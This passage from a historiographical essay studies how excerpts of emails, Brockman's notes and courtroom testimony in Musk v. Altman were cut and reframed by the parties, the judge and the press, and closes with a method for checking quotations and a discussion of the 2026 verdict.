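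OpenAI's main explanation is that "committed" referred to a particular demand. According to the commentary, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time, and agreeing not to recruit OpenAI's staff away. Brockman and Sutskever felt that accepting those terms and later creating a company without him would be deceptive, so they never accepted. This is plausible, and Musk's email of September 20 independently confirms that he was demanding some kind of commitment. But the board seats and the other terms come from OpenAI's 2026 commentary, and Brockman does not mention them in the lines that OpenAI printed.

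In its commentary, OpenAI also answered an accusation that is easier to deny than Musk's. It wrote that no one ever told Musk "they'd accepted his terms when they hadn't," but Musk's complaint was that they let him believe OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI added that the founders' preference for a b-corp "was not a secret." That may be true of the preference in general, but it is hard to reconcile with Brockman's use of the word "correctly."

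### The September 2017 call notes

Musk's lawyers quoted another set of notes to argue that he had wanted any new company to serve the nonprofit's aims and OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor."

In the call notes that OpenAI published, Musk tells Brockman that they need to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp or something." A C-corp is an ordinary corporation. When Musk's lawyers quoted this remark, they supplied the word "remain," which makes Musk seem to be talking about keeping OpenAI's form rather than changing it. The lawyers mentioned earlier in the same paragraph that the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, but they hid that Musk was planning one when he made the philanthropic remark.

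Gonzalez Rogers then repeated the shortened quotation in her ruling. She wrote that Musk insisted throughout the discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor," keeping the lawyers' verb and omitting "essentially." She cited the exhibit itself, but her order does not mention that Musk went on to say he would work out "the whole B-corp thing tomorrow."

OpenAI overstated the case in the other direction. It wrote that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today." In the notes, Musk says only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form," and nobody on the call discusses how much investors could earn or who would own what. OpenAI also wrote that Sutskever, not Musk, suggested tying the for-profit to the mission. Sutskever did propose "a new entity beholden to the mission," and Musk agreed that it sounded better. But Musk had spoken of a philanthropic endeavor and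 of not losing the "moral high ground" before Sutskever spoke. Musk also said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. That remark makes it harder to present the idea as Musk's, and the commentary omits it.

The fuller notes seriously weaken the idea that Musk always wanted OpenAI to be only a nonprofit. But on September 20, after the talks had gone wrong, he wrote to the others telling them to continue as a nonprofit or do something on their own. A fair account of that month has to include the call and then this message. The notes are not a recording of the call, so even the words they attribute to Musk are someone's rapid summary of what he said.

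### The openness email of January 2016

OpenAI made the most important cut to the third text two years earlier, in the first round of the public argument. Its post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, published on March 5, 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), argued that Musk had understood that the mission did not require OpenAI to give away its most advanced technology, and quoted an email to him from Sutskever. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, "but it's totally OK to not share the science..." Musk had replied, "Yup."

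The ellipsis replaces a parenthesis in which Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes." The full email also gives hiring as a reason OpenAI was so open at the time.

OpenAI did not conceal the clause. The sentence in the post ends with a link to a footnote, and there is good evidence that the footnote reproduced the whole email. The next morning, sdan (2024), a GitHub user, posted a transcription of emails that match the ones the post cites, and it includes the parenthesis. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted the sentence in full that week and credited OpenAI's leadership with releasing it. So OpenAI published the awkward words but kept them out of the paragraph that reporters were most likely to copy. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit,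 Releases Private Emails* copied that paragraph with the ellipsis.

The same quotation leaves out a passage that would have helped OpenAI. Sutskever's email opens with a paragraph about a "hard takeoff," meaning a sudden and very fast jump in what an AI system can do. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would let someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware build the unsafe kind. This safety argument for secrecy comes before the remark about recruitment, and a reader who sees only the second paragraph, with or without its parenthesis, misses it.

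The rest of the thread also makes both sides of the email easier to judge. Musk had forwarded a message warning that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous, and OpenAI masked the sender's name in 2024. *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces a copy from the case that identifies the sender as Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab, DeepMind. The founders had set up OpenAI largely because they did not want Google to build advanced AI first. Within hours of Hassabis telling them to be less open, Sutskever found the argument persuasive enough to pass on. That could make the email look better or worse, depending on what one thinks of Hassabis's motives.

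Musk's "Yup" is also weaker evidence than OpenAI suggested. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, shows that he replied at 9:11 a.m., five minutes after Sutskever's email. Sutskever had made several claims, and the one-word reply does not show which of them Musk had thought about. The point came up again that March, when Brockman sent Musk draft answers for a fact checker at *Wired*. Brockman wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, because it could be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk answered, "Sounds good." This is better evidence that he accepted limits on openness, since he was approving words for publication.

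The *Wired* draft also bears on TheWrap's conclusion that OpenAI's openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic." Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for sharing everything early on, but he did not write "mostly." Within three months, the founders were ready to tell a magazine that the sharing might not last, though their draft left out the hiring motive. Musk had hiring in mind as well. In December 2015 he told Altman that "the whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. Sutskever's parenthesis is therefore evidence against the idea that openness was purely a matter of principle, and it counts against Musk nearly as much as against the others.

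### Headlines, timelines and dates of release

A party can slant a record through the titles it chooses, even if it quotes the documents in full. OpenAI gave its three posts increasingly pointed titles. The March 2024 post was called *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, the December 13, 2024 post was *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and the January 2026 post was *The truth Elon left out*. Someone who reads only the last two titles still learns OpenAI's conclusion.

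OpenAI's December post (OpenAI, 2024) opens with a timeline whose entries also serve as headings for the emails below. One entry states that in summer 2017 "we and Elon agreed" that a for-profit was the next step. The messages under that heading are more tentative. In a text to Zilis that July, Brockman reported Musk as saying that the nonprofit "may not be the right one now." A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans for AI and wrote that it was "maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied that the path had to include a for-profit from 2018, and Musk answered that he had "a tentative game plan." OpenAI's summary quotes Brockman's for-profit step but omits the next step he listed, a "government project" with two question marks for a date. By September Musk was certainly negotiating for a company, so the heading is wrong more about the date than about the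 substance. In its March post, OpenAI had dated the decision to late 2017.

The timeline also omits the September 20 email in which Musk demanded that OpenAI continue as a nonprofit or do something on its own. It goes from OpenAI rejecting his terms in September straight to January 2018, when he said the lab was bound to fail without Tesla. No entry is false, but a reader who relied on the timeline would not know that Musk had asked for the nonprofit to continue, or that Altman had written to him in its favor.

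In the heading of another entry, OpenAI writes that it started as a nonprofit, "which Elon questioned." The quotation beneath it joins Musk's remark that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" to his suggestion of an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit, with an ellipsis in place of a sentence about pay. In that sentence, Musk objected that giving staff a nonprofit salary plus stock in YC, the startup incubator that Altman then ran, would muddle their incentives. He did propose a corporation, so OpenAI's point holds, but few readers of the heading would guess that he was objecting to this pay arrangement. OpenAI printed the full email just below the quotation.

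The December post blacks out long passages, including the rest of Brockman's email about the three steps, so readers cannot recover that text by scrolling. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the redactions, such as other people's privacy, but it chose what to redact and did not explain its choices.

OpenAI color-coded the text in its January 2026 post. Blue marks the words that Musk's lawyers had quoted, purple marks Brockman's notes of what Musk said, and red marks emphasis that OpenAI added. The blue helps readers see quickly how little the lawyers quoted, while the red serves as advocacy by drawing attention to the lines OpenAI favors. When someone copies the text into an article or a message, the colors disappear, and readers may no longer be able to tell who said what.

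Musk filed his first suit on February 29, 2024, as VentureBeat reported, and OpenAI's first post followed five days later. Neither side had yet obtained the other's files through discovery, so OpenAI was choosing freely from its own. The legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024) treated the post as litigation in the court of public opinion. The December post appeared the same day as a court filing that contained emails among the founders, according to Axios' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing* (2024). The January 2026 post appeared a day after the judge sent the case to trial. OpenAI framed it as a reply to Musk's lawyers and did not mention her ruling, in which she quoted several of the lines that OpenAI accused them of leaving out.

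A newly sued company has to respond quickly, so the timing alone is not a sign of bad faith. But quick releases shape the first reports, and those reports have a lasting influence. The day after the March post, Fortune (2024) wrote that OpenAI had used Musk's emails "to show he backed the company's plans" to become a for-profit business. "To argue" would have been safer than "to show", since Musk had not yet responded with any emails of his own.

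Musk mostly used X for slogans. After the March post, he offered to drop the lawsuit if OpenAI changed its name to "ClosedAI," and InformationWeek noted that he did not address the emails. He later told Altman on X, "You stole a non-profit." Altman used the platform similarly. Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* (2026) quotes him looking forward to Musk's testimony as "Christmas in April." OpenAI's posts are slanted, but they contain documents that readers can use to check its claims, unlike Musk's joke about the company's name, which may well have reached more people.

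Court filings can serve the same purpose. Two days before jury selection in April 2026, Musk texted Brockman about settling. Brockman suggested that Musk drop his claims against the individual defendants, and Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. The judge kept the exchange from the jury, but The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported it in full because it had appeared in a court filing the day before Brockman was due to testify.

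### How the excerpts changed in the press

A small difference in wording suggests that most reporters took Brockman's words from the judge's order. Brockman writes "don't wanna say" in both Musk's brief and OpenAI's post, but the order has "don't want to say." Bloomberg Government used the order's wording and credited the judge's ruling. It also kept Brockman's condition that the statement would be a lie only if they were "doing b-corp" three months later.

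Other quotations of the passage left out the condition. Gonzalez Rogers included it in her account of the facts, but in her analysis of the fraud claim she wrote only that Brockman could not say he was committed because the representation would be "a lie," with no mention of what might happen in three months. The Next Web reported that he had described his public commitment to the nonprofit mission as "a lie." It also quoted the judge as writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive," omitting her words "could be read to." These changes turned a worry about a promise he might make into an admission about one he had made, apparently with the judge's agreement. The article also said jurors would see Brockman's "own handwriting," although he had typed the notes.

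Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff deliberately made the ruling sound more conclusive than it was, telling Bloomberg that it confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances." The judge had found that the facts were in dispute and that a jury should weigh them. The January 2026 account on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World was more accurate. It said that the notes were still under seal and allowed several interpretations, "some perhaps innocuous" and one that would support Musk.

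Reporters also confused the two meetings of November 6. In the order, Brockman talks with Sutskever and then writes about the b-corp and about not claiming to be committed. Fortune (2026), on the eve of the trial, placed the second of these lines after a meeting in which Musk had received assurances, which makes it look as though Brockman had just lied and then written it down. It also added "[He]" at the front of the line, so that Brockman seems to be describing someone else. It used another ellipsis to cut the two sentences between a September line about getting away from Musk and the one about reaching $1 billion.

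3DTested, a site that appears to republish another outlet's story, added Musk to the judge's sentence about the meeting with Sutskever. It also dropped a "not," so that Brockman seemed to say it was "super clear" how they would get to a b-corp, when he had written that it was not. The omission may be a copying error. PC Gamer called the notes a "memo," which suggests something Brockman sent to colleagues. It said they gave a very different picture from Zilis's February 2018 message to Musk, which said that OpenAI's leaders were still unsure whether to stay a nonprofit. The two differ less when Brockman's next sentences are included, because in them he is unsure how to get what he wants.

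Quotations can also be attributed to the wrong person. VentureBeat described Musk as writing with a plan to use Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow," and Gonzalez Rogers likewise wrote that he had proposed it. OpenAI had correctly explained in its March 2024 post that Musk forwarded someone else's email containing the phrase and called it "exactly right." His endorsement makes it fair to hold him to the idea, but the phrase and the accompanying page of reasoning about Google's budget and Tesla's cars came from a correspondent whose name is masked in sdan's copy.

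### Checking a quoted excerpt

In court, the rule of completeness can require a party that quotes part of a document to present the surrounding lines at the same time. The rule doesn't apply to excerpts published online, so readers have to find the surrounding text themselves.

1. Trace the wording back one copy at a time, from the article to the ruling or brief and then to the exhibit. Odd spellings help, because people who copy from one another repeat each other's variants.
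2. Cover the words outside the quotation marks and see what is left. In "remain 'essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor,'" the claim that Musk's lawyers wanted to make is in the word that he did not say.
3. Look hard at the joins. Check every ellipsis and bracket, any sentence that ends sooner than its author ended it, and quotations that sit side by side but come from different pages.
4. Read a few lines before and after, and establish who is speaking, to whom, and at what point in the day. In notes, a sentence may be the author's view, his summary of someone else's, or a draft of something to say later.
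5. Put back any "if," "maybe" or "could." These are the first words to disappear.
6. Treat the longer version with the same suspicion. Whoever supplied it also decided where to begin, what to black out and which lines to color.
7. Write down which parts of the original accusation survive the fuller text. With Brockman's notes, the claim that he confessed to a lie mostly does not, while the claim that he kept something from Musk does.

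If no fuller text is available, a historian should make clear who chose the excerpt, for example by writing "Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman as writing," and claim no more than that.

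## Depositions, courtroom testimony and verdicts

Brockman typed his notes in 2017 for his own use. In May 2026 he explained them to a jury as a defendant. By then he owned a stake in OpenAI worth close to $30 billion, and Musk wanted the court to remove him from the company's leadership. The notes and the testimony are both first-hand evidence about the same months, but he testified knowing how things had turned out and who was reading the notes, which he didn't know when he wrote them.

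### How lawyers and witnesses produce testimony

By the time a witness testifies in a US lawsuit, the lawyers have usually spent months with the documents. They take their own witnesses through the important ones and often rehearse the cross-examination. A lawyer is not allowed to tell a witness to lie but can suggest better wording. English barristers are not allowed to rehearse evidence with a witness. A witness who has reread his old emails several times may struggle to separate what he remembers from what he has just read.

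Lawyers' questions limit what a witness says. A deposition normally lasts up to seven hours, and witnesses usually have to answer even when their lawyer objects. Musk's lawyers deposed Sutskever on October 1, 2025. When one of them, Molo, asked what Sutskever's OpenAI shares were worth, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a figure, so he confirmed only that he still held an interest and that its value had risen since he left. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he did not know who else would be. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, noted on the record that Musk's side had highlighted passages in the documents it showed him, and Molo agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals. Highlighting can steer a witness's attention, and someone who reads only the transcript can't see which passages were marked.

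A false answer under oath is a crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the witness knew it was false, and they rarely bring charges over civil testimony. The Supreme Court made their task harder in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one, without mentioning that he had also had a personal account. The court threw out his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and held that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. A historian therefore needs to check whether a witness answered the question asked.

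Witnesses can also limit their answers to what they believe or remember. The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand* reports that Musk answered "I don't recall" when a lawyer asked whether he had told Zilis to file paperwork turning OpenAI into a for-profit corporation. In *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Wang (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he had directed associates to register a corporation in OpenAI's name. That evidence suggests he once knew the answer, but it cannot show that he still remembered it in 2026.

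Historians of early modern England face an older form of the problem. *Women, Legal Records, and the Problem of the Lawyer's Hand* (Tim Stretton, 2019) examines how far anyone can hear women litigants in papers that lawyers and clerks wrote. Lawyers drafted the pleadings using standard formulas, and clerks wrote down witnesses' answers in the third person. A widow's apparent account of her own poverty may be a phrase that her lawyer used for many widows. Modern court reporters take down every word, and witnesses are often filmed, so clerks now have little influence on the record. Lawyers still shape it, especially in sworn declarations, which they usually draft for the witness to sign. The statement by xAI's former finance chief about disappearing messages is a declaration of this kind. He may well stand by all of it, but a transcript of him being questioned would be better evidence of what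 he saw.

### What the witnesses said about November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, it announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Testimony later supplied much of the missing detail. Murati and Toner appeared at the trial only on video, while Sutskever and Altman testified in person.

| Witness | Knew first-hand | Learned from others | Interest when testifying |
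|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | What Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, a fellow researcher | Much of the rest of his memo to the board | Held OpenAI shares |
| Murati | What Altman and OpenAI's general counsel each told her | What the two men had told each other | Had founded a rival lab |
| Toner | The board's discussions and its dealings with Altman | How Altman treated his executives | Had lost her seat when he returned |
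| Altman | His own words and intentions | Why the board dismissed him | Defendant who could lose his job |

Sutskever's deposition revealed motives that he had no reason to write down. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." This emerged when Eddy read him a sentence from a *Wall Street Journal* article and asked whether it was correct. He confirmed that sentence but corrected another, which claimed that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. He testified that he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. He had not spoken to the reporter, so his answers are a useful check on her sources.

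He also described a call, on the weekend after the dismissal, in which Anthropic's leaders discussed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. He was on the call, so he could say who spoke and that the idea was soon dropped, but he did not know which side had made the first approach.

### Where Sutskever's memo came from

In the 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors that autumn, Sutskever accused Altman on the first page of a "consistent pattern of lying." He wrote it because one of the directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but a copy survived and became an exhibit. On May 11, 2026, he confirmed to the jury that he had written it (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

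Much of the memo came from Murati, as Eddy's section-by-section questioning showed, although Sutskever was chief scientist and had worked with Altman for eight years. She had supplied most or all of the screenshots, including one of texts between Altman and Brockman. The memo said that the incubator YC had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Murati was also the source of an unflattering claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier job, and Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it. He also did not talk to the other people the memo named as witnesses, because it "didn't occur" to him.

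Some of it came from his own experience. He said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demands of Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. But he admitted that he did not know exactly what those demands were.

The most serious safety allegation in the memo was second-hand. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed review by the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the board or whether Altman had opposed sending it there. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

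Eddy then asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, and that he had instead learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." Carlo Ginzburg, a historian of the Inquisition, gives a reason to value such an answer. In *The Inquisitor as Anthropologist* (1989), he observed that suspects often told inquisitors what they were expected to say, so many trial records reveal little except the inquisitors' own ideas. He learned more from the *benandanti*, peasants in northeastern Italy who said their spirits went out at night to fight witches for the harvest. The inquisitors had never heard of this and kept asking about it, so they recorded answers they could not have suggested.

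Much of Sutskever's testimony consists of Molo reading from the memo and Sutskever replying "Correct." Those replies establish that Sutskever wrote the words and believed them in 2023, but Molo chose which words to read. Sutskever's remark about first-hand knowledge weakened the memo that Musk's lawyers relied on, but it did not give OpenAI the retraction that Eddy seemed to want. Because the remark served neither side well, it is less likely to have been rehearsed, although a witness who wanted to stay out of other people's disputes might also have prepared such an answer.

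### Murati, Toner and Altman under oath

Murati had more direct knowledge of the safety-board episode than Sutskever did. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She then asked Kwon and found that, in substance, he and Altman "were not saying the same thing." She said that Altman had not told her the truth. She could testify to what each man told her, but she had not heard what Kwon said to Altman, and whether Altman lied or misunderstood Kwon depends on that.

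Murati also testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, because the memo describes the same dispute between the same three people. If she is right, Altman may have tried to skip the review, but the model still got one. Molo asked Schizer, the expert on nonprofit boards, to assume that it did not.

Peters set Murati's testimony beside two earlier accusations, Sutskever's memo and a 2024 podcast in which Toner said that executives had shown the board evidence of Altman lying. On the safety-board episode, Sutskever was repeating Murati, and the directors had heard from both of them, so their statements add little to her account unless her screenshots or Kwon's testimony support it. The general charge against Altman has a broader basis, since Sutskever described his own experience with Pachocki, and Toner and Tasha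 McCauley had dealt with Altman as directors.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had earlier made similar points when not under oath. In her first interview, weeks after the dismissal, she said that the board had wanted to strengthen OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). She later complained that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). This consistency supports her account, though people also repeat mistaken accounts consistently. Under oath, she had to be more specific about the executives she had left unnamed in her podcast interview. She said that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s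 ouster*).

Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision to dismiss Altman, and that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Murati's own messages give a different impression. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours on the Sunday and Monday after his dismissal, and she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you." Anyone reading only these texts would think she was hearing the case against Altman for the first time. The texts date from the time and the testimony from years later, but the testimony is better evidence on this point because Murati was writing to the man whose dismissal she had helped bring about, and had good reason not to mention her part in it.

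Toner has reason to emphasize Murati's part, because the directors took nearly all the blame. The memo is better evidence of Murati's role, since Sutskever separately named her as his main source. Field also describes a list of complaints about Altman's management, dated September 30, 2022, that Murati apparently shared with him directly. Toner's remark that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind" is an opinion about someone else's state of mind, and her being under oath does not make it stronger evidence.

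Reports of the same testimony can conflict. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati as saying Altman was "creating chaos." Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) applies the same words to Musk. Murati joined OpenAI after Musk left its board, so Bloomberg almost certainly mixed up the names.

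Altman's reported answers about his honesty add little to the record of November 2023. Molo was asking him to judge his own character, and no answer could have helped a historian much. Altman did not accept the other witnesses' description of him. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so." Molo also asked whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, and he said he had heard people say that. Narrower questions, such as what Kwon told him about the safety board and when, would have been more useful.

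### Brockman explains his notes

Molo called Brockman as a witness before OpenAI had presented its side, so the jury first heard him explain the notes under questioning by opposing counsel. Pressed on the line "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", he said that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters. He described the entries in general as expressions of frustration, not a concrete plan. Musk's lawyer asked how often he had rehearsed that explanation, according to Wang. Yuan (2026) reported in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman also testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

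In *Fiction in the Archives* (1987), Natalie Zemon Davis studied the letters in which sixteenth-century French people, most of them accused of killing someone, asked the king for a pardon. A notary helped each supplicant put the story into words. The law favored killings in sudden anger or self-defense over planned ones, and the stories accordingly feature insults, drink and rage. Davis was interested in what supplicants thought would make a story believable, and she did not try to separate the facts from the storytelling. By "fiction" she meant the shaping of a story, which could still be true.

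Musk's lawyers accused Brockman of scheming against a donor. Brockman's explanation that his notes expressed frustration rather than a plan answers that accusation so well that it was fair for Musk's lawyer to ask whether he had rehearsed it. The explanation may still be true, because people do vent in private notes.

A court in Davis's period checked a pardon story against local evidence before ratifying it, and a historian can check Brockman's explanation against the notes. It fits some entries better than others. Several lines sound like a tired man thinking aloud. But days after the meetings of November 6, he put the heading "our plan" above an entry about possibly switching to a for-profit. The word "maybe" in the entry supports him, but frustration alone does not explain the heading. His claim that he never committed fits his private decision not to say that he was committed. It fits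 less well with the message to Zilis, in which, by Judge Gonzalez Rogers's account, he assured Musk that he wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. That was not a commitment to keep it, but Musk could easily have taken it as one.

Brockman's admissions are more reliable evidence than his explanations. He agreed that he had put no money into OpenAI to get his stake, and that he owed duties to the nonprofit. Molo then asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, and he conceded that he had not. That is undisputed, but Molo supplied both the phrase "given back" and the idea that everything above a billion was extra. Brockman became visibly more energetic when Eddy questioned him for the defense. A transcript would not show that, and the change may mean only that she asked him about things he enjoyed remembering.

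### Musk's account and his own messages

Musk told the jury that his faith in OpenAI had passed through three phases, which Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026) describes as enthusiastic support, growing uncertainty, and finally the conviction that "they were looting the nonprofit." This is plausible, since people often lose trust gradually, but it also helped his case. OpenAI argued that he had sued too late, so he needed an account in which he became certain only recently.

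OpenAI's lawyers answered with a text exchange from February 2018. As Musk was leaving the board, Zilis asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing." He replied "Close and friendly," and added that they would try to recruit three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. California Insider prints the verb he used for recruiting as "remove," but "move" fits the sentence better. On the stand, Musk agreed that Zilis had carried information between him and OpenAI. The exchange weakens the picture of Musk as a trusting donor whom others kept in the dark, because he had arranged a source inside the company and was hiring from it, but it does not show what Zilis later told him. She testified that the messages about recruiting were more nuanced than they looked, but she had joined the suit on Musk's side and is the mother of four of his children.

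Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, found a more damaging message in one of Musk's public Twitter posts. He first got Musk to acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and said what he meant. Then he showed the post, from September 24, 2020, in which Musk had written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk answered that he had meant it at the time but that Altman had later reassured him by text message. A historian can test this answer by finding the text message and checking its date and wording.

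Another exchange supports Musk's account. He recalled complaining to Altman about Microsoft's $10 billion investment and thought he had called it a "bait and switch." His lawyers produced messages from 2022 in which he used that phrase about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, and Altman replied, "I agree it feels bad." Musk had remembered the phrase correctly, and his anger in 2022 fits his third phase, but he had already stated the essence of his complaint in the 2020 post.

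Hostile questioning sometimes made Musk's answers clearer. On April 29 he said that a for-profit arm was acceptable if it capped investors' returns. When Savitt returned to the subject the next day, Musk added that this depended on how high the cap was, since a "super high" one would make OpenAI "really a for-profit." His own lawyer had not drawn out as clear a statement of his position. Musk complained that Savitt's questions were "designed to trick me," and some probably were.

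When witnesses recall a conversation that nobody wrote down, their accounts can be checked only against each other. Altman described a "hair-raising" moment in 2017 when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. In Bloomberg's version, Musk replies that he hasn't thought about it much, but maybe he should pass it to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien word the answer differently. Neither report mentions a 2017 record of the exchange. Altman introduced the reply with "something like," so the words can't be treated as a direct quotation from Musk.

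### Comparing testimony across cases

Savitt suggested that Musk's trial testimony about a 2018 term sheet outlining OpenAI's planned for-profit arm differed from his earlier sworn testimony. Historians can compare a witness's accounts in this way to find changes in the story. They can also compare hundreds of accounts from across an industry to identify what lawyers taught witnesses to say.

Ronald Davis and other public health researchers built the Deposition and Trial Testimony Archive (DATTA), a searchable collection of thousands of transcripts from tobacco lawsuits. Several teams published studies of it in the journal *Tobacco Control* in 2006. Melanie Wakefield, Kim McLeod and Cheryl Perry examined what company witnesses said about why young people start smoking, and found that they stressed the influence of friends and parents and played down advertising. Jack Henningfield, Christine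 Rose and Mitch Zeller compared the companies' testimony on addiction with their public statements, and found that their position in court had changed much less than their public one.

An executive who blames peer pressure in a single transcript might be giving a personal opinion, but when executives from competing companies give the same answer over many years, a shared legal strategy is the more likely explanation. Similar answers are not necessarily false, however, because honest witnesses to the same event also agree.

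Historians of AI could start on a smaller scale by comparing the depositions that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave in 2025 with their trial testimony in 2026, to see which answers became smoother after preparation. Altman and OpenAI's other leaders may also have to testify in the copyright and injury suits. If lawyers ask them about the safety board, their answers will be worth comparing with Murati's.

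### The verdict of May 18, 2026

Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that in the trial's second week, Gonzalez Rogers said it came down to "who the jurors are going to believe." In the closing arguments, covered in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Molo told jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman, and Eddy claimed that every other important witness and all the documents corroborated him. Her claim was too broad, because Murati, Toner and Sutskever had all cast doubt on Altman's honesty, though they said less about what he had promised Musk.

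The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. For the breach of charitable trust claim, the cut-off was August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the federal suit. For unjust enrichment it was August 5, 2022, and for the claim that Microsoft had helped the breach it was November 14, 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Field (2026) reported that the jurors found two claims too late and that the third failed because one of those two had. The third was evidently the claim against Microsoft, which depended on the breach claim.

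The jury was only advisory. Judges can use an advisory jury when a claim carries no right to a jury trial, but the federal rules still require the judge to find the facts herself. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's answer at once and dismissed the claims. *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reported that Musk accused her on X of using the jury "as a fig leaf." He was right that the decision was legally hers, but nine jurors had weighed the evidence independently, and she agreed with them.

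Under the ruling, Musk gets nothing on these claims unless a higher court revives them. The ruling also gives historians a limited finding about Musk himself. The time limit on a claim like his generally starts once the plaintiff knows of the harm or has reason to suspect it. The jury and the judge evidently thought he had reached that point before the cut-off dates, but they may have found only that he had good reason to suspect the harm.

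The ruling does not settle whether anyone wronged Musk, because jurors can decide that a complaint is too old without deciding whether it is true. Musk nevertheless wrote afterwards that the only question was "WHEN they did it." The jurors also did not find that OpenAI's leaders had kept their promises, or say whose account of 2017 they believed. The verdict left open OpenAI's counterclaims over Musk's $97 billion bid and his attacks in the media. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that Gonzalez Rogers allowed those counterclaims to proceed in 2025.

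Neither the judge's January order denying summary judgment nor the jury's May verdict decided whether Brockman deceived Musk, so neither can be cited as proof that he did or did not. In the order, the judge considered only what a reasonable jury could conclude. She did not weigh Brockman's notes against his explanation, which the jury had yet to hear. The jurors did weigh evidence, but only on timing.

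Ginzburg compared the two professions in *The Judge and the Historian* (1991), written after an Italian court convicted his friend Adriano Sofri, a former leader of a radical left-wing group, of ordering the 1972 murder of a police officer. The case depended largely on a former comrade who confessed 16 years after the killing. Ginzburg argued that judges and historians both need proof but should treat gaps in it differently. Historians may fill a gap with what was probable in the circumstances if they mark it as conjecture, but a judge who does the same may send an innocent person to prison.

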